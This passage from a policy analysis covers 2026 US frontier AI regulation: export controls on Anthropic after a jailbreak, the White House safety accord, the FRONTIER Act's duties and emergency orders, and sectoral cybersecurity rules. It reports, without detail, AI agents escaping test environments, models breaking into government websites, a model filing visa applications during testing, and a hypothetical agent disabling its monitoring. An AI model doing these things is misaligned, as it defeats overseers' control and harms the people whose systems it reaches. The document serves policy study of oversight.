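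White House officials at first told WIRED that they would allow a re-release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible, and no developer is known to have done so. After two weeks of negotiation, the department accepted much less. On June 26 it restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and on June 30 it rescinded the controls on both models. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak that started the dispute and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic does not keep its commitments.

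Supporters of the White House's approach can point to this case as a success. The government acted within days of learning of a flaw, faster than any bill could have passed, and the flaw was fixed after 18 days. The companies also began work on a severity scale, which the industry had lacked. Officials were improvising because the review framework was not due until August, so June may be too early to judge them fairly.

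But officials took three different positions in less than three weeks. They first asked for withdrawal over one jailbreak, then demanded a guarantee against all jailbreaks, and finally accepted a fix for the original one and further commitments. A company can't plan a release around a standard that changes this quickly. Lau and colleagues report that Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, complained that the conditions for approval "change constantly" and that not even the administration knew what they were. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had its own interest in the matter, but he can hardly be called hostile to the administration's aims. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that ad hoc action could make the United States lose its lead in AI and still let dangerous models through.

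The criticism about secrecy seems stronger than any criticism of the decision to act. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials could meet much of that demand without Congress by publishing which kinds of jailbreak trigger a control and what a company must do to have it lifted. But they could not bind a later administration to those criteria, which is one reason to write the power into law, as the FRONTIER Act would do for emergency orders.

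### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, after consulting its science office and the national cyber director, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI had not planned to do. OpenAI agreed to offer the models at first only to a small group of American organisations that the White House had vetted. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not the company's "preferred" method and hoped for a more "sustainable" arrangement for later launches. About two weeks later, after further government testing, OpenAI released the models to the public.

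This is the best example of voluntary review working as its supporters intend. The government got its tests, the delay was short, and nobody went to court. If every developer behaved like this, a statute would add little beyond making the arrangement permanent.

It is unclear, though, how voluntary the delay was. The request came while Anthropic was still negotiating over its controls or had only just been released from them, and OpenAI could see how refusing might hurt it. Any good system of voluntary review depends on some such pressure, but the pressure works best when companies can tell what will trigger it. Otherwise their least risky choice is to agree to whatever officials ask, whether or not it improves safety. Companies may also become less willing to tell the government about weaknesses they find, which would undermine the claim that cooperation brings earlier access.

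Lau and colleagues report that a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light" and said that "no such permission is required or granted". That is consistent with section 3(c) of the order. It also means no official had to explain why two weeks of testing were enough, or why some firms got the models before their competitors. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who sponsors a rival bill, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access to the newest models.

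### The accord of September 29

The escape of OpenAI's agent in July exposed a gap in the June order, which provides for government access only when a company plans to release a model. By September, companies were disclosing more cases, including some in which OpenAI's models had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites.

In September 2026, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, on September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control.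 Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

On paper, the accord goes well beyond the June order by covering models in training and risks other than hacking. It also asks for more than the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023, which centred on security tests before release. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether to turn the measures into law eventually. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vance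 praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Trump signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and he asked Congress to make the new term law. The order did not put the accord into effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

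On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

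The task force soon had to respond to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during testing. It told companies to report any rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. At a meeting on October 15, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system through which companies warn the government early of hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting,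 according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met with the six companies and agreed on the dates below. These dates come from a White House statement reproduced in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Part of the accord | What each company agreed to do | By |
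|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The wording of these promises varies in strength. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "committed" to the internal standards but "will aim" to have the committee meet. Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company also hires its own auditor a month before its minimum standards must be in place. Because those standards are internal to the company, an auditor could report full compliance even if they are weak.

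By early December, the government had a task force and a timetable but no completed audit under the accord. A statute passed in September would probably not have produced an audit in ten weeks either, but it could have set penalties for companies that miss deadlines. Nothing in the accord makes a missed deadline an offence, although the Federal Trade Commission can sue a business that deceives consumers, which might in principle include breaking a public safety promise. The administration seems to have recognised the limits of self-policing. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator for frontier models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers.

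### Antitrust law and the pledges to slow down

Some companies promised more in September than the White House had asked for. Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access. Altman said the same day that he agreed and would match the commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar promises. On September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

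OpenAI's slowdown is evidence that companies will sometimes restrain themselves without a law. It is not decisive, because the company slowed down after its models had broken into other people's systems. On September 29 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule.

The pledges also led four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini to file a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Lau and colleagues note that OpenAI paused its training anyway. The plaintiffs' theory is that customers pay for products that improve through competition, and rivals who agree to improve them more slowly deprive customers of that benefit, much as rivals who agree to limit output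 do.

The plaintiffs must show an agreement. If one chief executive publishes an essay and another independently decides to follow it, that is normally lawful. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's looks more like an exchange than Musk's or Hassabis's praise does, so the case against Google and SpaceXAI seems weaker. The companies could argue that they slowed down to prevent harm rather than to raise profits, but American courts have been reluctant to accept public safety as an excuse for restricting competition.

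The suit matters for the White House's position whether or not it succeeds. Voluntary restraint works best when rivals act together, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, but antitrust law discourages such coordination. A president's approval offers little protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held, in a case about oil companies, that informal encouragement from officials did not make price-fixing lawful. Under the accord, the six companies are to meet regularly and set safety standards. Courts usually treat that kind of cooperation more leniently than a limit on output, but the two could be hard to distinguish if a standard meant delaying a model.

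Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, the Associated Press reported, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Only Congress could grant a lasting exemption. In July, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Companies that wanted to agree to build those models more slowly would probably need broader protection.

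## The case for a targeted federal statute

Supporters of a targeted statute agree with the White House that most companies working on AI need no new federal rules. They disagree about the few companies at the frontier, whose duties they want Congress to write into law. Their argument has four steps:

1. The gravest risks come from a handful of developers.
2. Those developers can bear duties that would cripple a small firm.
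3. A clear law is more predictable than orders that officials issue case by case.
4. Congress should therefore bind those developers and leave everyone else alone.

Anthropic published an early version of this argument in October 2024, in the essay *The case for targeted regulation*. The company urged governments to act within 18 months to make frontier developers publish safety policies, under rules simple enough to avoid needless burdens. That period ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

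The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most developed attempt to turn the argument into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. One of them, Florida Republican Scott Franklin, praised it for covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

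### How well the premises hold up

Frontier development is concentrated for now. Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates in *Congress moves at tech pace* that about five companies would fall into the bill's top tier. The five cases of escaped agents that Cross counted in 2026 all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, although other firms may have disclosed less. The case for a targeted statute is weaker for foreign developers. A Chinese company that offers a model to Americans might be legally covered, but the Commerce Department would struggle to audit it or collect a fine. If foreign open-weight models reach the level of Mythos Preview, a statute will have given defenders time to fix their software but will not have removed the danger.

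The claim about burdens is stronger. A company in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or more than $3 billion a year, so a compliance staff costing $30 million a year would add at most about 1%. The same staff would ruin most start-ups. David Sacks, quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, accuses Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to a company's own advantage. Exempting start-ups partly answers this charge, because a rule that doesn't apply to them is a poor way to hold them back. Sacks's suspicion has more force where a new challenger has raised enough money to fall under the rules but has no experience of complying with them.

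The government's treatment of Anthropic in June is the best evidence that regulation needs to be more predictable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review took place before the letter and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic therefore had some reason to wonder whether safety was the government's only motive. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that even if officials had the technical facts right, they needed a standard process for checking the claim and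 choosing a proportionate remedy.

A statute can also be vague. The FRONTIER Act is much clearer about procedure than about how safe a model has to be.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), depends heavily on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

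- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold applies to a "single incident," so it would exclude 5,000 separate ransomware attacks that each cost $1 million, even if criminals used one model for all of them and the damage totaled $5 billion. The definition also leaves out discrimination and job losses, and it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. But it covers risks as well as actual harm, so officials do not have to wait for a disaster.

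The duties come in three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of those below it. Revenue and AI spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
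| **Large frontier developer** | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission an annual audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| **Very large frontier developer** | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

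A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, warns that a company that spends heavily but earns little revenue could fall outside the top tier.

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell the police within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as incidents. One is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The other three count even if nobody gets hurt: unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it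 and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bill does not define "loss of control". Parshall reads the term as including any escape from a test environment, and wants Congress to confirm that. On his reading, OpenAI would have had to report its agent's escape in July, although it disclosed the incident about as quickly as the bill would require anyway. The bill's provisions on internal use would have helped more. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, and this duty could have covered the prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

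But the bill's list of what a framework must include does not expressly mention secure test environments. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, was seeking in August to fill this gap with new language on containment. He also wanted a committee session in September to amend the bill.

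The annual auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework passes. Judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough is the IVO's job. The IVO sends its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company cannot hide bad findings from the government. The company then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The under secretary receives this opinion within 30 days of the original report. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy.

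King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways to meet them. He likes the bill because it doesn't write today's technical standards into law. An IVO can change its tests when models change, while Congress might take years to amend a statute. This is an advantage, but each company would choose its own IVO, and competition for customers does not always favour the strictest examiner.

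Most violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts separately. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company that only just meets the top tier's revenue test. It would be a much smaller share of the largest companies' revenue.

The penalties also have a gap. A very large developer can be fined for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or missing a deadline for a reply. It must describe what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry them out. The under secretary's regulations might add that requirement. Without it, a company could receive a bad assessment, reply on time and change nothing. It would probably break no rule as long as it followed its published framework. The government's main remedy would then be its emergency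 power, which applies only when the danger is much graver.

Most of the system would also take a while to start, although the emergency power has no such delay. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and companies would have a year from enactment to publish frameworks. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the department first licenses one that can take on a client. Even if Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, companies would probably not have had to hire an IVO before 2028.

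### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

An IVO has to decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The natural reading is that the IVO compares expected values. It would multiply each possible benefit by its probability, add up the results, do the same for each possible catastrophe, and see which total is larger.

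Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If the model is also likely to speed up medical research enough to save 200 lives a year, it easily passes a test that weighs expected lives saved against expected deaths.

A good argument for weighing a model's benefits is that a rule against any catastrophic risk might prohibit every frontier model. The White House's brief demand for a guarantee against all jailbreaks would similarly have kept Anthropic's models off the market. The benefits and the danger may also come from the same ability, such as Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws. The Food and Drug Administration makes similar judgements when it approves a drug with dangerous side effects for a serious disease.

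Because the test compares a model's total benefits with its total risks, the developer of a more useful model may leave more avoidable risk in place. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would halve the chance of the attack in the example, saving an average of five lives a year. A sensible regulator would want the company to install it, but the model already passes without it. Congress could also require developers to take every precaution whose cost is small compared with the harm it is likely to prevent. American courts often judge negligence in roughly this way.

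The result also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the chance of the attack were 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected toll would be 250 deaths a year and the model would fail. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened. The bill also doesn't define "benefits", so a developer's profits might count, even though most of the people at risk will not share in them.

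Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill lets companies decide for themselves whether to release a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to do so. He is right about the release decision, since no company needs an IVO's approval first. Below the top tier, nobody outside the company has to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. But his criticism understates the check on the largest companies, whose IVOs continually review that judgement and must report again within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. That could be too late for an open-weight model, which its developer can't recall.

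### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO finds that an agent inside a very large developer has learned to disable its monitoring, and that it has access to tools which could shut down hospital networks in several states. If the secretary issues an order two days after hearing from the IVO, and the company takes all the time it has to respond, the case could run as follows:

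| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO concludes that the model's safeguards are inadequate and that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | The IVO's 72 hours for referring the matter to the secretary end |
| 5 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 8 | Congress must have a copy of the order |
| 15 | The company asks for an expedited hearing on the last possible day |
| 45 | The secretary must decide the case |
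| 50 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 140 | A final order issued on day 50 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

Before issuing the provisional order, the secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. In that case, the secretary must explain the urgency in writing and give the company that chance promptly afterwards. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The secretary may limit the order to certain uses or users, so here the department might stop the agent's work on outside networks but let the company study it in isolation.

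At the hearing, the secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The company can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the secretary has 14 days to answer. Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully breaks one can go to prison for up to 10 years.

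A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn an order that is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this deferential standard, judges mainly ask whether the official considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation.

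Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final order. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary appoints, decides the company's first appeal. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an equally short shutdown under the FRONTIER Act could begin and end without a judge considering the evidence. The company would still be better off than Anthropic was in June, because it would have written reasons, an expiry date and known conditions for getting its model back. The secretary also couldn't keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts.

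The bill may use "imminent" more broadly than the word suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Taken literally, this covers any model that poses such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court would probably expect more urgency, but Congress could settle the matter by requiring that the harm itself be near.

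The secretary can issue an order against any frontier developer, but only an IVO has a duty to refer a danger, and only top-tier developers must hire an IVO. Parshall points out that the under secretary is not required to pass on an alarming incident report from a smaller developer, and the secretary is not required to act on one.

### Would the bill have barred the June export controls?

Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action that evaded the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

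The June 12 letter clearly limited the release of two frontier models, but the government may not have done so on that ground. Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Miller reported that when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks". Diversion is the export-control term for technology reaching people who are not supposed to have it. Foreign spies could use a model to sort intercepted messages without putting 50 lives at risk, so the letter would probably have survived on its stated ground.

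Anthropic could reasonably have replied that the clause also applies if catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the government's reason, and that the dispute began with a jailbreak that might have let users get help with attacks. If internal documents showed that officials mainly feared a large cyberattack, a judge could have found the letter unenforceable. But this would have been an awkward argument for Anthropic, because it would have had to claim that officials feared a catastrophe the company itself thought unlikely. It was saying publicly that the jailbreak was narrow, and that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to the whole industry, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

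The clause gives officials an incentive to cite espionage rather than catastrophe, even when the underlying worry is much the same. If they cite catastrophe, they must provide reasons, a hearing and an expiry date, none of which is required for an export letter citing espionage. Congress could remove the incentive by applying Section 8's procedure to any order that takes a frontier model away from American users, whatever the stated reason. The clause would have done even less about the White House's request to OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, because making a request unenforceable has no effect if the company has already agreed to it.

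Parshall has the opposite concern, that the clause might restrict the government too much. If a model were attacking computer networks, the cybersecurity agency, the FBI and perhaps the Pentagon would all respond, but only the Commerce Department could order the model's developer to shut it down on catastrophic-risk grounds. The bill doesn't explain how these agencies would work together.

### From the Great American AI Act to the November revision

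The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal. In early June, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which also dealt with workers, cybersecurity and research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's preemption of state law, according to King.

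Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a bill limited to frontier AI. The table compares it with the draft, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers with the heavier duties** | Revenue above $500 million | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours |
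| **Emergency orders** | None | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days with renewals |
| **Who licenses IVOs** | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029 | A new under secretary, with no comparable funding |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection from retaliation | No protection |
| **State laws** | Preempts laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Preempts new duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |

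The bill covers a narrower subject than the draft but is stricter towards frontier developers. This fits the case for targeting, since Congress can debate severe rules for a few companies without settling what AI will do to jobs.

Dropping whistleblower protection is hard to justify on those grounds. The draft would have prohibited AI companies from punishing employees or contractors who lawfully reported a violation of federal AI law. A worker who suffered retaliation could have got the job back with double back pay. The July bill would let anyone, including employees, report an incident confidentially, but it would not protect an employee whose company found out. Employees may be the first to see a problem, as the reported warnings inside OpenAI about its testing suggest. Parshall thinks Congress could restore the protection with a four-line amendment, and ARI also criticizes the omission.

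Parshall also complains that the under secretary would have no power to investigate incidents, for example by issuing subpoenas. This is a serious weakness in the lower tiers. The bill gives the under secretary more power over the largest companies than Parshall acknowledges, because the under secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident and see the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials.

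Most specialists thought the July bill much better than the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", according to King. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of comments from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it for concentrating on a few companies and leaving the rest of the industry alone. Trahan's office chose favourable comments, but several included reservations. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI made the same objection more sharply, arguing that preemption would begin immediately while the market for IVOs would take years to develop.

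Trahan went further than AVERI had asked. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the updated version no longer preempts stronger state laws. It keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider it one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, but the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

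The change answers the strongest objection to the July bill but may make the new one harder to pass. In July both lead sponsors promised developers clear national rules, and Trahan described "a single, clear national standard" as part of what companies would get. If states can add stricter duties, companies get less in return for accepting the federal ones. By December 4 Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, although Trahan said they were still talking. They have little time left, because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

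## The case for sectoral regulation

The FRONTIER Act would place its duties on the companies that train the most capable models. Advocates of sectoral regulation focus instead on the hospitals, power companies, software makers and DNA suppliers whose defences determine whether an attack succeeds. A cyberattack damages a particular network, and the people who run and regulate that network know which machines they can switch off. The law already forbids most of the harmful conduct, since breaking into a computer or making a biological weapon is a crime with or without AI. A well-defended target is also safer whichever model the attacker uses, including one that a foreign company trained.

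### Regulating conduct and building resilience

In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, a Mercatus Center brief, Mittelsteadt (2024) argues for sectoral regulation on the grounds that laws about conduct last longer than laws about models. AI changes every few months, but people have wanted to stop fraud, theft and murder for centuries. The brief's example to follow is the Federal Communications Commission's ruling that an existing law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices, which made clear to callers that the law applied without requiring a new statute. The brief grew out of work with Dean Ball, who was later the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan.

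Mittelsteadt still wants the government to act. Much of the brief is about giving agencies enough staff and equipment, for example to clear the backlog in the National Vulnerability Database, which engineers use to look up software flaws. Mittelsteadt also asks Congress to narrow the definition of critical infrastructure, which covers more than half the US economy, including casinos and zoos. With so much to protect, agencies will do a poor job of protecting essential sites such as power stations.

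The brief also opposes requiring developers to certify that a model is free of risk before release. It argues that laboratory tests can't establish this, and that society learns about a technology's dangers by using it widely. That approach is sensible for spam or faulty chatbots, where mistakes are frequent and small, but much less reassuring for a pathogen, where the first mistake could cause severe harm.

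Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed a broader version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb attacks and recover from them without having to predict them. They doubt that governments can restrict dangerous abilities to a few actors for long, because the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling.

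Supporters of sectoral regulation also point out that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A persuasive email about an unpaid invoice may come from an accountant or a thief, and the model drafting it can't easily tell which. An email provider has more evidence, because it can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where any links lead. The argument is weaker for requests that are dangerous in almost any context, such as a request for instructions for making a pathogen more deadly.

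Britain has tried sectoral regulation as national policy. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It did not create an AI regulator or give the principles statutory force. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In 2026 the medicines, finance and communications regulators still supervise AI in their fields, while the AI Security Institute tests frontier models.

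The institute complicates the case for sectoral regulation. The government preferred to rely on existing regulators but found that it still needed a separate body to study the models, because a medicines regulator, for example, has no reason to find out whether a chatbot can attack a computer network. However, it set up the institute without the legal power to make developers hand over their models.

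American agencies have also been slow to work out their role. Mittelsteadt reports that a 2020 executive order directed agencies to identify their existing powers over AI, and only 12% complied. The order came weeks before a change of administration and put nobody in charge, so the low compliance may be weak evidence against sectoral regulation. Still, this approach requires many agencies to act, and a president can't assume they will.

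### Patching the most dangerous flaws in 72 hours

Cybersecurity shows how a sectoral rule can respond to AI risks without regulating AI developers. CISA's *BOD 26-04*, issued on June 10, 2026, requires civilian agencies to sort software flaws by risk and uses four questions to set patching deadlines, including one of 72 hours. CISA had recognized that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack on those who haven't installed it.

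| Question about the flaw | Who answers it | Answer that leads to the 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Can people reach the affected system from the public internet? | The agency that runs the system | Yes |
| Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers have already exploited? | CISA | Yes |
| Can an attacker automate every step? | CISA | Yes |
| How much control does a successful attacker get? | CISA | Total |

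CISA publishes its three answers for every catalogued flaw, so an agency only has to work out where it runs the software. Two agencies with the same product may therefore face different deadlines, with three days for one that uses it on a public gateway and longer for one that keeps it on a closed internal network. In some cases, according to CISA's (2026) notice to subscribers, an agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, because patching does not remove an intruder who already has access.

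The directive makes good use of scarce staff, but a flaw, however dangerous, qualifies for the 72-hour deadline only after attackers have exploited it. A model like Mythos Preview can find flaws that nobody has exploited yet. An attacker with such a model could use a new flaw against many targets at once before CISA lists it.

It is also too early to know how well agencies are complying. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that they have 180 days to meet the new deadlines, a period that ends on December 7, 2026. The directive covers neither national security systems nor private companies. It does affect some companies indirectly, through government purchasing:

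- *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies must review their contracts to make sure that contractors who run federal systems can help them comply.
- FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by December 7.

The directive is only advice for power companies and hospitals. The defence technology association AFCEA reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to follow it.

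The Gold Eagle clearinghouse, launched on July 14, is meant to deal with software flaws before attackers find them. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its intended tasks as coordinating the search for flaws, verifying reported flaws, deciding which matter most, and helping distribute patches. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun receiving and ranking flaws. Coordination is useful because several companies may run similar models over the same open-source program and report the same bug to its few maintainers.

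Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes. A company that reports an unpatched flaw gives away information that would help an attacker, so success depends on whether industry trusts the system, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Companies can also use the competing state and private schemes described in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), another note from Wiley. If reports are scattered among them, Gold Eagle will be worse at spotting duplicates. It also can't fix the software, and the backlog of Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers suggests that they need more people at least as much as better-sorted reports.

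### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

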